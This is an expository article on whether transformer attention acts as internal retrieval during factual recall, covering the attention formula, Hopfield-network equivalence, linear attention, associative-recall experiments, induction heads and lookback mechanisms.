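# Is Transformer Attention a Form of Internal Retrieval? The Evidence from Factual Recall

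## What would it mean for a transformer to retrieve something?

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for machine translation. Its central component, attention, lets the network use other words in the text when it processes a word, and is usually described in terms borrowed from search. The network compares a query with a set of keys, each with a value attached, and passes on the values in proportion to how well their keys match the query.

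Read literally, that describes looking something up. Many researchers do read it more or less literally, and some connect it with associative memory, which returns a stored item when given a related or partial cue instead of a numbered address. But a language model can take an answer either from the text it has just processed or from a fact it learned in training that appears nowhere in that text. Attention computes its keys and values from the text, so it is fairly clear what it would mean to search the text, but much less clear what it would mean to search what the model learned in training. The question matters because models fail in odd ways. In the reversal curse, for instance, a model that learned "A is B" cannot answer with A when asked about B.

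### From text to prediction

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the tokens so far. A token is a word or a piece of one, though in English tokens and words mostly coincide. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), a model given the phrase "so long and thanks for" might assign a probability of 0.44 to "all" and 0.33 to "the". To produce text, a program picks a token from the distribution, appends it and runs the model again.

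During training, the model makes the same kind of prediction, and after each one an optimisation procedure adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine how the network transforms its input, so that the token that really came next becomes more probable. Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta, has 405 billion weights and learned from more than 15 trillion tokens. Nobody enters facts into it, but a model that is good at continuing "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is" must have something in its weights that favours "Virginia Woolf". A model therefore learns about the world as well as about grammar by predicting the next token. The weights stay fixed after training, while the model computes a new set of numbers, called activations, for each prompt, the text it receives as input.

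Inside the model every token position has a running vector, a list of numbers that begins as an encoding of the token. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call it the residual stream. It has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Each layer reads the stream, computes something from it and adds the result back in. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) gives the update at each position as a plain sum:

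new stream = old stream + attention output + MLP output

Because layers only add, what one layer writes stays available to every later layer unless some layer cancels it by adding its negative. (Models also rescale the vector along the way, which makes no difference to anything below.)

The MLP layer, also called the feed-forward layer, multiplies the vector at a position by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. In the original transformer, the first matrix expanded the vector from 512 numbers to 2,048, and the second reduced it back to 512. The layer uses the same matrices at every position and processes each position separately. In the question "Which continent is Kenya located in?", an MLP layer working at "Kenya" has no access to the word "continent" unless an earlier attention layer has moved information from that word to "Kenya".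 Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of their textbook, say that attention is the only component of the transformer that takes input from other positions.

Attention can only carry information forwards, because a causal mask blocks each position from reading later ones. Without the mask, the model could copy the answer during training, when it predicts the next token at every position at once. This matters for retrieval because the model computes what an early position holds without any input from later words, including a question at the end.

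After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by one more matrix. This gives a score for each token in the vocabulary, and the scores become the probabilities of the next token.

### The attention formula

An attention layer contains several heads that run in parallel, eight of them in the original design. Each head has its own learned matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V, which turn the residual stream at a position into three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. The head then computes

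Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

Q is a table with one row for each position's query, and K and V hold the keys and values in the same way. The superscript T swaps K's rows and columns so that QKᵀ contains the dot product of every query with every key. A dot product multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, so it is large when the vectors point in similar directions. Each query and key has d entries. Softmax exponentiates every score and divides the result by its row's total, which leaves positive weights that sum to one in each row. Before this step, the mask sets the scores of later positions to minus infinity, whose exponential is zero. Multiplying by V then gives each position a weighted sum of values. A fourth learned matrix, W_O, converts that sum back to the size of the residual stream.

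Dividing by √d affects how selective a head is. If the entries of queries and keys were independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot products would have variance d. With d at 64, as in the original model, scores around 8 or −8 would be common. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that scores of that size push softmax into a region where the training signal nearly vanishes, so they divided by √d, which reduces a raw score of 16 to 2.

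Suppose a position has three keys to read from, with scaled scores of 2, 0 and 0. The exponentials of these scores are about 7.39, 1 and 1, and dividing each by their total, 9.39, gives weights of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. If the corresponding values are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the output is (0.79, 0.11, 0.11). This matches none of the three values but is closest to the first. If the softmax had used the unscaled scores of 16, 0 and 0, the output would have matched the first value to within a millionth.

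How close a head comes to a clean lookup thus depends on the gap between the best score and the rest, and on the number of rivals. With two rivals, a gap of 5.3 is enough for a weight of 99 percent. If the winning score stays at 2 but there are 999 rival keys that score 0, its weight drops below 1 percent, and the gap must grow to a little over 8 to bring it back to 79 percent. Softmax never gives an unmasked position a weight of exactly zero, so every head blends to some degree. Whether the blending matters depends on the actual numbers in trained models, which the formula alone does not determine.

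### Where a head reads and what it copies

Elhage and colleagues showed that the four matrices of a head do two separable jobs. W_Q and W_K act only through their product, W_QᵀW_K, which determines the attention weights, meaning which positions the head reads and how strongly. W_V and W_O also act as a single product, W_OW_V, which determines what the head takes from the positions it reads and what it adds to the stream at the destination. These products are usually called the QK circuit and the OV circuit, but they can also be called the "matching part" and the "output part".

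"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" uses a thought experiment to separate matching from copying. A model is run once to record every head's attention weights, then run again with those weights held fixed. In the simplified models the paper studies, which have attention layers but no MLP layers, the scores for the next token in the second run are a linear function of the input tokens. This is because the matching part has already set how much each head takes from each position, and the model only has to copy and add.

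They also found that this division of labour causes errors in small trained models. Suppose a head reads from an earlier "keep" and raises the probability of "mind" after "in" and of "bay" after "at", as in "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". The matching part links "keep" to the current word, and the output part links "keep" to the next word, but nothing in the head links the current word to the next one. The head must therefore also raise the probability of "keep in bay" and "keep at mind", which a table of stored phrases would not do.

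The attention formula is easy to describe in terms of storage. *Attention as Binding* (2025) describes each row of K as an address and the corresponding row of V as content. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), an overview of the field, describes the matching part as determining where to look and the output part as retrieving the information found there. Both descriptions explain the formula well, but they would fit a head with random weights equally well.

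### In the prompt or in the weights

Suppose a prompt contains the records "Kenya has marker dax" and "China has marker fep" and then asks for the first marker. The answer is in the prompt. If the prompt is only "Which continent is Kenya located in?", the model has to draw on its weights to answer correctly. Both examples come from *From Parameters to Answers* by Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026), who worked with Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model. They used the records to find a direction in the model's activations that tracks which supplied item a prompt requests, then removed that direction from their measurement of how the model handles the continent question. This precaution makes sense only if selecting an item from the prompt and recalling a learned fact might be different operations.

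Factual recall means producing a fact that the model learned in training and that is not in the prompt. Such a fact has a subject (Kenya), a relation ("is located in") and an attribute (Africa). The usual test gives the model the subject and relation and checks whether it produces the attribute.

Terms for the wider distinction vary. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2026) contrasts contextual knowledge, which comes from the input, with parametric knowledge, which training embeds in the weights. It notes that models often ignore the supplied text when the two conflict. *Complementary Roles of Activation and Parametric Memory in Few-Shot Learning* (2026) uses "activation memory" for what a model keeps from the text it has processed. In a transformer, this consists of the keys and values of all tokens so far, which the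 program saves in a key-value cache to avoid computing them again. The system discards this cache when the run ends (*Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory*, 2025), but the weights remain.

*The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (Al Mubasher and Awad, 2026) describes attention as a "soft read from a memory" whose contents depend on the input. This matches the formula, since every row of K and V corresponds to a token in the text, and no row corresponds to the fact that Kenya is in Africa. If attention helps recall that fact, then either an earlier layer has already written something about Africa into the residual stream at a position the head can read, or the head's own output matrices help produce it. Neither process quite fits the picture of a query finding its key.

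### Four tests

"Retrieval" can be stretched until any computation that uses stored numbers counts. In the sense that matters here, it means selecting content that already exists by matching a cue against it, and passing that content on. A process that does this should satisfy four conditions:

1. The content exists before the query.
2. Selection depends on a match between a cue and an address.
3. The output carries the selected content, and not an average or a fresh computation.
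4. Changing the match or the content changes the output accordingly.

Content in the prompt easily meets the requirement that it exist before the query. Because of the causal mask, the key and value at "dax" are complete before the model processes the request for a marker. It is harder to tell whether content in the weights meets the requirement. The weights exist before the query, but a pocket calculator also exists before anyone types 4,817 × 293, and it doesn't store the product. The weights might store "Kenya, Africa" the way a printed multiplication table stores an entry, or they might only produce "Africa" when given "Kenya".

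If retrieval requires a match, some of what attention does is not retrieval. In one-layer models, Elhage and colleagues found heads that mostly read from a fixed relative position, such as the previous token, largely regardless of which token is there. This is useful for moving information, but it is closer to using a numbered address than a cue. *Key-value memory in the brain* (Gershman, Fiete and Irie, 2025) compares keys to a book's index, which helps a reader find a subject but does not explain it, and values to the text on the page. In this comparison, the cue has to match the key but need not resemble the content it leads to.

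No attention head would meet a strict ban on averages. Gershman and colleagues observe that the ideal rule in a noiseless memory is to return only the value with the best match. But that rule is fragile, because a small disturbance can make it return the wrong item. Softmax separates the items less sharply and is more robust. The condition therefore has to be a matter of degree. An output that is 79 percent one value easily meets it, and one in which the best match contributes less than 1 percent fails, but where to draw the line between them is partly a matter of choice. Re-encoding by the output part is harmless as long as different contents still give correspondingly different outputs.

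In *Memory Retrieval in Transformers*, Dinh, Ding and colleagues (2026) ran the kind of experiment needed to test the last condition. They took pairs of prompts with the same number of tokens but different correct completions. While a model processed one prompt, they replaced its keys, values or both with those from the other. They tried this on several open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. When they swapped only the values, the models gave the other prompt's answer in at least 50 percent of cases (OLMo 2) and up to 90 percent (Qwen 2.5). When they swapped both keys and values, every model gave the other prompt's answer 100 percent of the time. When they swapped only the keys, the models did not switch to the other answer, but they gave the original one only about 30 to 40 percent of the time.

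We would expect this pattern if the model uses keys to find information and values to carry its content, but the three results are not equally strong evidence. Replacing both keys and values leaves so little of the original prompt to read that a perfect score is not very surprising. Changing the keys lowered accuracy, but almost any damage to the model could do that. Dinh and colleagues compare the loss to having a word on the tip of the tongue, which is one of several possible interpretations. Swapping only the values provides the strongest evidence, because it changed the output to a specific answer that the experimenters could predict. This shows that attention delivers the content, but not where the model stored it, because earlier layers, including MLP layers, had contributed to those values before any head read them.

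## Is attention mathematically the same as reading from a memory?

In one sense it is. Attention weights follow the same formula as one step of a Hopfield network, a model of associative memory introduced in 1982, and a simplified version of attention amounts to writing items into a matrix and reading them back. These results don't show how much of an attention head's computation they cover, or whether its output is a single stored item or a mixture of many.

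### From exact lookup to weighted average

A dictionary in a programming language returns a value only if the query equals one of its keys. It might return "Africa" for "Kenya" but an error for "Kenia". *Content-addressable memories as a computing primitive for today's AI and beyond* (Manea, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes associative memory hardware that compares a query with every key at once and outputs either an exact match or a graded similarity score. With similarity scores, the hardware can still find the closest key when the query is damaged or incomplete.

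*Hopfield Networks Is All You Need* (Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar development in neural networks. Memory networks, from 2014, scored each item by its dot product with the query and returned the item with the highest score. This is a proper lookup, but it is hard to train because a small change in the scores usually doesn't change which item is returned, and so gives no signal about how to improve the scores. A 2015 version replaced this selection with softmax, and the transformer built on that.

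Softmax attention can range from a lookup to a plain average, depending on how the scores are scaled. If we multiply all the scores by a number β before applying softmax, then as β grows, nearly all the weight goes to the best match, and the output approaches that of a best-match lookup. At β = 0, every item gets the same weight, so the output is the average of all the items, whatever the query.

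### One step of a Hopfield network

John Hopfield's network has d units, each set to +1 or −1, and a list of patterns to remember. It assigns an energy to every possible state, with low points at or near the patterns. If the network starts from a damaged copy of a pattern and keeps flipping units in whichever direction lowers the energy, it tends to settle on the original. With ξ for the current state and x_i for the patterns, the energy is

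E = −Σ F(x_iᵀξ), where F(z) = z²

Because the patterns interfere with each other, the classical network can hold only about 0.138d random patterns if we tolerate small errors, or 14 for 100 units. A steeper F reduces the interference by giving a close match more weight relative to a partial one. Krotov and Hopfield showed in 2016 that F(z) = zⁿ raises the capacity to the order of dⁿ⁻¹, and Demircigil and colleagues showed in 2017 that an exponential F raises it to about 2^(d/2). But at that limit the network no longer corrects errors, because the region around each pattern from which it can recover shrinks to nothing.

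Ramsauer and colleagues extended the exponential version from ±1 to ordinary numbers. Their energy is

E(ξ) = −(1/β) log Σ exp(β x_iᵀξ) + ½ ξᵀξ + constant

The first term is low when ξ points towards a stored pattern, and the second stops ξ from growing without limit. To find the way downhill, we differentiate. If X is the matrix whose columns are the patterns, the slope of the first term is −X softmax(βXᵀξ) and the slope of the second is ξ. Subtracting the whole slope from ξ cancels the old state and leaves

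ξ_new = X softmax(βXᵀξ)

A full step downhill cannot overshoot here, although it can in general. The logarithmic term, with its minus sign, curves downwards everywhere, so its tangent at the current state lies above it. Replacing the term with that tangent gives a bowl-shaped function that is never below the true energy, and ξ_new is the lowest point of that function. Each update therefore lowers the energy or leaves it unchanged.

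The update is also attention. If the patterns are keys, ξ is a query and β is 1/√d, then softmax(βXᵀξ) gives exactly the attention weights. Multiplying the weighted sum of keys by one more matrix turns it into a weighted sum of values.

Ramsauer and colleagues also proved that the number of random patterns the network can store grows exponentially with d, and that one update is typically enough to retrieve a pattern. The error after one update shrinks exponentially with β times the pattern's separation, which is its dot product with itself minus its largest dot product with any other pattern. Retrieval in one update matters for the comparison because a transformer runs each attention layer only once.

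With the constants from the worked examples and a failure probability of 0.001, the exponential capacity formula guarantees only about 7 patterns in 20 dimensions and 11 in 75. These are lower bounds, and the real capacity may be much higher. But the examples also fix β at 1, while attention lowers β as d grows. *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* analyses random keys with attention's own scaling and finds that the number of keys a head can tell apart grows roughly as e^(2√d). That is slower than exponential growth in d, but the number is still large. For d = 64 and a thousand keys, the noise has less than a thousandth of the signal's power.

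### One pattern, a few or all of them

In the earlier example, match scores of 2, 0 and 0 gave the output (0.79, 0.11, 0.11). Raising the first score to 8 changes the output to (0.9993, 0.0003, 0.0003), which for most purposes is the first value. A score of 8 is not extreme when d is 64, because a query identical to one random key has a scaled score of about 64/8 = 8 with that key. Unrelated keys score around 0, give or take 1.

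The Hopfield network can also feed its output back in as the next query. Suppose the patterns are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the query starts at the first. With β = 8, the scores are 8, 0 and 0. The first update puts a weight of 0.9993 on the first pattern, and further updates leave it there. With β = 2, the scores are 2, 0 and 0, and the first update gives a weight of 0.79. The next two give 0.66 and 0.57, and the state drifts towards (0.33, 0.33, 0.33), the average of all three patterns. An attention head would stop after the first update, at 0.79, although the network does not settle there.

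The network has three kinds of fixed points, which are states that an update leaves unchanged. The first lies close to a single pattern that is well separated from the rest. The second, called a metastable state, lies near the average of a group of patterns that resemble each other but not the rest. The third lies close to the average of all the patterns and occurs when none stands out. Only a fixed point near a single pattern amounts to retrieving an item in the ordinary sense.

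Ramsauer and colleagues examined BERT, a 2018 Google language model that reads text in both directions at once, to see which of these cases real heads resemble. For each head, they counted how many tokens it took to make up 90 percent of the attention weight, and they sorted the heads by the median count. The table converts their thresholds to a text of 512 tokens.

| Tokens that make up 90% of the weight | What the head averages over | Where such heads are common |
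|---|---|---|
| More than 256 | Most of the text | First layer |
| 65 to 256 | A large group | Layers 3 to 5 |
| 17 to 64 | A medium group | Last layers |
| 16 or fewer | A small group or one token | Layers 6 to 8 |

So averaging was common, and sharp selection occurred mostly in the middle layers. The heads in the first layer averaged so broadly that Ramsauer and colleagues proposed replacing them with fixed-shape averages that don't depend on the text's content. In a smaller BERT that they trained, many middle-layer heads became selective after about 9,000 to 10,000 training steps, as the model's error dropped markedly. That timing suggests selection is useful, though it doesn't show that one caused the other.

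The counts are a weak test of retrieval. A head can spread its attention over 16 tokens and still fall in the most selective class, and a head that puts all its weight on a comma also counts as selective. Because BERT has no causal mask, the proportions may also differ in models that generate text.

### Writing to a matrix

A Hopfield network normally returns the same kind of thing it matches. There is an older and simpler memory that links a key to a different value. It stores each pair as an outer product, a matrix that contains every entry of the value multiplied by every entry of the key, and adds the matrices up:

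M = Σ v_i k_iᵀ

To read from the memory M, we multiply it by a query q, which gives Mq = Σ v_i (k_iᵀq). This is a sum of the values, each weighted by how well its key matches the query. If the keys have length one and are at right angles to each other, reading with k_1 returns exactly v_1. If the keys are not at right angles, other values can mix into the result, which is called crosstalk. For example, with k_1 = (1, 0) and k_2 = (0.6, 0.8), reading with k_1 returns v_1 + 0.6v_2.

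At most d keys can be at right angles to one another in d dimensions, so any more keys than that will cause crosstalk. *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* puts the ratio of noise to signal at about N/d for N random keys. A thousand keys in 64 dimensions would therefore produce noise with about 16 times the power of the signal, but the same keys caused almost no crosstalk under softmax.

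If we remove the softmax from attention, the output at a position is Σ v_i (k_iᵀq). This equals Mq, where M = Σ v_i k_iᵀ, so we can add up the products v_i k_iᵀ before the query arrives. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) recounts that Katharopoulos and colleagues proposed this as linear attention in 2020, to reduce the computation needed for long texts. Each token adds one outer product to M, and each query reads from M. The matrix stays the same size however long the text is, unlike the key-value cache, which grows with each token.

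Softmax attention fits the same scheme if we first pass queries and keys through a function φ chosen so that φ(k)ᵀφ(q) equals exp(kᵀq/√d). Liu, Bai and Bouganis (2025), in *GatedFWA*, write the resulting memory as Σ v_i φ(k_i)ᵀ, up to the order of the factors, and divide by the softmax total at the end. Linear attention does build its memory matrix, but here φ(k) has infinitely many entries, so no program can build the matrix. In practice, a transformer keeps the list of keys and values and compares the query with each key. The identity explains why softmax attention has less crosstalk, since the keys have far more room to differ, but it doesn't describe what the computer does.

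Linear attention pays for its fixed size in accuracy. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) calls interference its central failure, and notes that the basic version has no way of sharpening the match or forgetting stale items. Newer versions change how the model writes. A forget gate shrinks the old contents at each step. The delta rule first reads what the memory already returns for the new key, then writes only the difference:

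M_new = M + η(v − Mk)kᵀ

Here η sets the strength of each write. Suppose η = 1 and we write v_1 and then v_2 with the same two overlapping keys as before. Reading with k_2 then returns exactly v_2, but reading with k_1 returns 0.64v_1 + 0.6v_2, so the newest item is stored exactly while the older one is distorted. Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention, both from 2025, combine the delta rule with forgetting.

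### Where the equivalence stops

A Hopfield network updates its state repeatedly until it stops changing, while attention makes a single update. Smart, Bietti and Sengupta (2025), in *In-context denoising with one-layer transformers*, found tasks where a single update works better than continuing until the state settles. They trained a small transformer to remove the noise from a vector, given a set of clean vectors from the same source. In one version, all the clean vectors lay on a sphere whose orientation changed from prompt to prompt.

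The clean original of the noisy vector was usually not among the vectors supplied, so returning the nearest stored vector would usually give the wrong answer. The best answer is an average of the candidates, weighted by how likely each is to have produced the noisy vector. For vectors on a sphere, softmax attention computes exactly this average in the limit of a long prompt, and training brought the models close to it. Smart and colleagues show that the trained layer takes one step down a Hopfield energy defined by the prompt, and that this step gives a better answer than retrieving any single stored vector.

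This complicates the retrieval view. The mathematics of associative memory fits the model perfectly, but the output matches nothing in the memory, so by the earlier definition the model is estimating rather than retrieving. The equivalence therefore can't show whether a head is retrieving or estimating.

Another difference is how the values relate to the keys. In the derivation by Ramsauer and colleagues, the values are the keys multiplied by a matrix, so they can contain nothing that the keys lack. A transformer's separate value matrix removes that limit. The attention weights are the same either way, but with separate values the output need not be a possible query, so the head can't simply feed it back in. The energy therefore describes how the head matches queries to keys, and has little to do with what the head outputs. The next layer doesn't continue the energy descent either, because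 it computes different keys with its own matrices. The outer-product memory allows separate values, but its simple form lacks the sharp matching of softmax.

The most important difference for factual recall is that a classical Hopfield network stores fixed patterns in its connections, while an attention head computes its patterns anew from each prompt. The head's weights determine only how to compute them. Ramsauer and colleagues designed a layer whose patterns are learned in training and then fixed, which would be a memory for facts in the full sense, but it is not the attention layer of a language model. The identity with Hopfield networks therefore supports the retrieval view for information in the prompt. For facts in the weights, it provides at most an analogy, which fits other parts of the network better (a later section explains how weight matrices can store facts).

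### Storing an item and finding it

The capacity theorems above assume that the query already resembles the right key, but in a language model it often doesn't. A head may need to start from "Kenya" and find "Nairobi", two words whose vectors need not be similar, so the query and key matrices must have learned to connect them. Adler (2025), in *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention*, asks how many such connections one attention layer can hold. This limit is on addressing, not storage, so a value can be intact in the prompt even when the layer has no way to match it to the query.

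Adler treats the connections as arrows between items. The layer must find the target of each arrow whenever both ends appear in the prompt. Its query and key matrices have a limited number of entries, each with limited precision, so they can encode only so many different sets of arrows. The total key width across all heads must therefore grow at least roughly in proportion to the number of arrows divided by the size of the residual stream. In experiments with 64 to 512 items, accuracy rose sharply at about the predicted width.

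Splitting the same width among several heads also helped, even when each item had only one target. There are more items than dimensions, so their vectors overlap, and a head that handles fewer items picks up less noise. In the most realistic test, Adler trained a single transformer layer on 6,144 words, using fixed word vectors from GPT-2, an older OpenAI model. The layer had to learn a fixed partner for every word. Given a word, it then had to find which of 16 pairs in the prompt contained that word's partner and return the other member of that pair. With a total key width of 512, the better multi-head versions came close to perfect accuracy. Single-head versions with a width of 256 or more either failed completely or stopped improving at about 81 percent.

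That test relies on both the prompt and the weights. The answer is in the prompt, but the layer needs thousands of learned associations to find it. Attention comes before the MLP layer in a transformer block, so those associations must be in the attention weights. Evidently, attention weights can store knowledge about what to look for, even when the answer itself is in the text.

### Context as part of the cue

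The Hopfield derivation has a single query, but what people recall also depends on their situation. Choraria, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Gated Associative Retrieval*, add a bias to each item's match score before softmax, depending on how well the item suits the context. The right item receives a weight of at least 1 − ε if its score exceeds the best rival's by

(1/β) ln((1 − ε)(N − 1)/ε)

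where N is the number of items. With three items, β = 1 and ε = 0.01, this is the gap of 5.3 from the earlier example. If the context contributes 3 of that, the query has to contribute only 2.3. A vague query can therefore succeed in a helpful context, and a misleading context can defeat a good one.

Choraria and colleagues tested a simplified version on Llama-3-8B, Meta's open model, using SST-2, a set of sentences to label as positive or negative. Showing the model a few labelled examples raises its accuracy to about 95 percent. The researchers instead took the model's internal vector for a sentence without examples and added a context vector, the average change that examples produce across many sentences. They then scored every word in the vocabulary by its dot product with the sum. This reached up to about 86 percent accuracy, so much of the examples' effect is the same for every sentence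 and works by simple addition. In a similar test with prompts such as "the capital of France is", a context vector from correct examples favoured the right answer, and one from deliberately wrong examples shifted probability towards competitors.

It is less clear that this supports a theory of memory. The 86 percent is the best result from a search over layers and context strengths, on a task with two possible labels. The "memories" were the vocabulary vectors that the model uses to score its next token, not the keys of any attention head. The simplification also dropped the feedback between context and retrieval that distinguishes the full theory. The remaining step is to add a vector that represents the task, which earlier researchers had shown to work without appealing to Hopfield networks.

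Kawata and Suzuki (2026), in *Transformers as Measure-Theoretic Associative Memory*, change the memory instead of the cue. They treat a prompt as a mixture of documents, each with a tag and its own probability distribution over tokens. (A measure generalises such a distribution and lets the documents be infinitely long.) The query carries one document's tag, and the model must predict a number that depends only on that document, such as how positive its tone is. Softmax attention can give high weight to tokens with the right tag and average their features, and an MLP layer then computes the answer from that average.

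Kawata and Suzuki prove that a shallow transformer of this type can learn the task, and that no other method's error can shrink faster with more training data, apart from constants in the exponent. The proof requires smooth distributions, few documents and well-separated tags, so it assumes away most of the addressing problem that Adler studies. Linear attention has difficulty with the same task because it can't concentrate its weights sharply enough. The head combines selection and averaging by selecting one document from the mixture and averaging within it, so an output that matches no single token can still depend on a successful lookup.

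## Do trained models use attention to find information in the prompt?

An attention head can look things up if its queries and keys have suitable values, but training might never produce such values. To find out, researchers train small models on tasks that are hard to solve without a lookup, or interfere with particular heads in large language models. Both kinds of experiment show that many heads find information in the prompt by matching, and that others do something quite different.

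### Recalling one pair out of many

The standard task is associative recall. The prompt lists pairs, such as "K 7, R 2, M 9", and then gives a cue, such as "R", and the model should answer "2". The experimenters draw new pairs at random for every prompt, so the answer can't be in the weights. The model can't tell which pair it will need until it sees the cue, so it has to keep them all.

Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, trained a transformer and two recurrent models, each with about 600,000 weights, on prompts with 16 pairs. Recurrent models read one token at a time and summarise the text so far in a state of fixed size. The two tested were an LSTM, a design from the 1990s, and Mamba, a 2023 design in which each token influences what the state keeps. The transformer answered 100 percent of the cues correctly, Mamba 97.8 percent and the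 LSTM 0.5 percent, about what guessing among 256 possible targets would give. The transformer needed 12 passes through the training data and Mamba 30.

Agarwal and colleagues count Mamba among the designs that cannot properly retrieve by content. That seems too strong for a model that got 97.8 percent right. But the list had only 16 pairs, and a model with a fixed-size state should have trouble with a long one.

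*Latest Exact Match Attention* (Brösamle, 2026) tested models with two layers and one head per layer on lists of up to 4,096 pairs. Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent design that uses the delta rule, failed once the list became too long for its state. Softmax transformers did better because their key-value cache grows with the list, but they learned to handle long lists only if training started with short ones.

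Brösamle also built a transformer that can only do exact lookups. It rounds every entry of a query or key to +1 or −1, and each head returns the value of the most recent key that equals the query, or zeros if no key does. After training on lists of only 8 pairs, this model recalled almost perfectly from lists of 4,096. During training it used a softer rule that gradually hardened into the exact one. A model that kept the softer rule could handle only a few hundred pairs. Most of its errors came from small contributions from wrong keys, since cutting off weak matches largely restored recall at 4,096 pairs.

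Language models perform worse when their attention is restricted to exact lookup, which suggests that ordinary attention does more than that. From 77 million weights upwards, Brösamle's exact-match models performed only as well as softmax models with 55 to 57 percent as many weights. Some of that gap probably comes from the training method, since about 10 percent of the heads in the largest model never found a match. We therefore can't use this comparison to measure how much of ordinary attention consists of useful blending.

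The last section's estimates of how many keys a head can tell apart assumed random keys, and trained models can do better. In *Separate and Amplify* (2026), Maselko used a variant called Tuple-Structured Associative Recall, which separates finding an item by its symbols from finding it by its position. Transformers with fewer than ten entries in each query and key reached perfect accuracy, and also handled longer prompts than they had trained on. They did it by spreading the keys out so that any two were at least a minimum angle apart, and making the vectors long enough for softmax to pick one.

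To see why this works, suppose each vector has only two entries, and 16 keys are evenly spaced around a circle, 22.5 degrees apart, with the query pointing at one of them. If the matching key has a scaled score of s, its two neighbours each score s × cos 22.5°, or 0.924s. The gap is 0.076s, so when s is about 70, the gap is 5.3 and the matching key gets 99 percent of the attention weight. Vectors of greater magnitude can therefore make up for having few dimensions, provided the keys don't bunch together.

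Explicit lookup can also help recurrent models. In *Associative-State Universal Transformers* (2026), several recurrent variants stayed near chance (12.5 percent) on associative recall. More expressive state updates didn't help, but adding a few slots that store exact pairs did. The paper gives only weak evidence for transformers, because its transformer reached just 25.4 percent and had more weights than the recurrent models.

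### Induction heads

Transformers that learn associative recall usually do it with an induction head. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, argued that such heads also do much of the work when large models learn from examples in the prompt. An induction head depends on a second head in an earlier layer. Suppose the prompt contains "K 7" and, much later, "K" again:

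1. At "7", a previous-token head reads the position just before and writes "K" into the residual stream.
2. At the second "K", the induction head forms a query that matches positions preceded by "K". The key at "7" fits.
3. The induction head copies "7" to the current position, which makes "7" more likely as the next token.

A single layer could not do this. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that "7" and the second "K" have no information in common until an earlier head has moved the first "K" to the position of "7". The process is easy to follow in Brösamle's exact-match models because each head reads at most one position. Their two heads carried out these steps. Softmax models trained on the same task did the same, but put some weight on other tokens. When a cue had appeared with several targets, the exact-match model gave the latest one, while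 softmax models divided their prediction among them.

The induction head meets all four conditions for retrieval, as long as its attention weight is concentrated enough. But it relies on the previous-token head, which fails the matching condition because it reads one step back whatever token is there.

The details are more complicated in models with more layers, but the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) finds that the basic principle survives. One complication is that heads can copy meanings as well as tokens. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found heads that copy whole words or concepts and work alongside the token-level ones. When they disabled the token-level heads, models paraphrased passages they would otherwise have copied word for word. The concept-level heads were responsible for translating single words, where the output word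 doesn't appear in the prompt. This still fits the definition of retrieval, because the head selects the meaning and passes it on.

Heads can also chain lookups. Given "a = 3. b = a. c = b. c = ?", a model has to get from c to b, from b to a and from a to 3. In *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers*, Muşat (2024) proves that D such steps require at least log₃(2D) layers, assuming that one position can read another only if they already share some information. This assumption means that the number of tokens a position has information about can at most triple with each layer. Five steps therefore need at least three layers. The large language models that Muşat tested solved chains of up to five equations almost perfectly. In three small transformers trained on three-step chains, with 12 layers and one head per layer, four heads solved the task and most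 of the others did nothing useful.

### Lookbacks

An induction head finds the token that followed an earlier copy of the current token. Answering questions about a story usually requires a more flexible mechanism. Suppose Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the question is what Carla believes the cup contains. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* traces how Llama-3-70B-Instruct answers such questions.

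The model makes two copies of a piece of reference information. It places one copy, the address, at an earlier token alongside some content, and the other, the pointer, at the later position where it will use that content. An attention head then turns the pointer into a query and the address into a key, matches them, and copies the content to the later position.

The model uses two of these lookbacks to answer the question about Carla. It labels characters, objects and drinks by their order of appearance, so at the word "coffee" it stores an address that combines "second character" and "second object", along with the content "second drink". Carla and the cup in the question supply the matching pointers, and the first lookback returns "second drink". The second lookback uses that label as its pointer and returns the word "coffee".

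The evidence comes from transplanting the vector at the final position from one story to another. In the donor story, the characters and objects appear in the opposite order and the drinks are different, so the right answer is the first drink, tea. When the vector came from a layer between 34 and 52, the model's answer changed from "coffee" to "beer". When it came from after layer 56, the answer became "tea".

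"Beer" is not the right answer to either question. That answer is hard to explain unless the transplanted vector represented "first drink" and a later layer looked up the first drink in the current story. As in the earlier experiment that swapped only the values, the model gave the specific answer the researchers had predicted.

The model finds the number in "second drink" by matching the names in the question, then uses that number by matching it against another vector. Both steps depend on a cue, as recall from an associative memory does. But "second drink" is also partly a numbered address, which an associative memory is supposed to do without.

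### Disabling heads

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) describes how researchers find induction heads. They give the model a random sequence of tokens followed by the same sequence again, and measure how much weight each head puts on the token that came after the current one the first time through. To test whether the model depends on these heads, they disable the highest-scoring ones and compare the drop in performance with the drop from disabling other heads.

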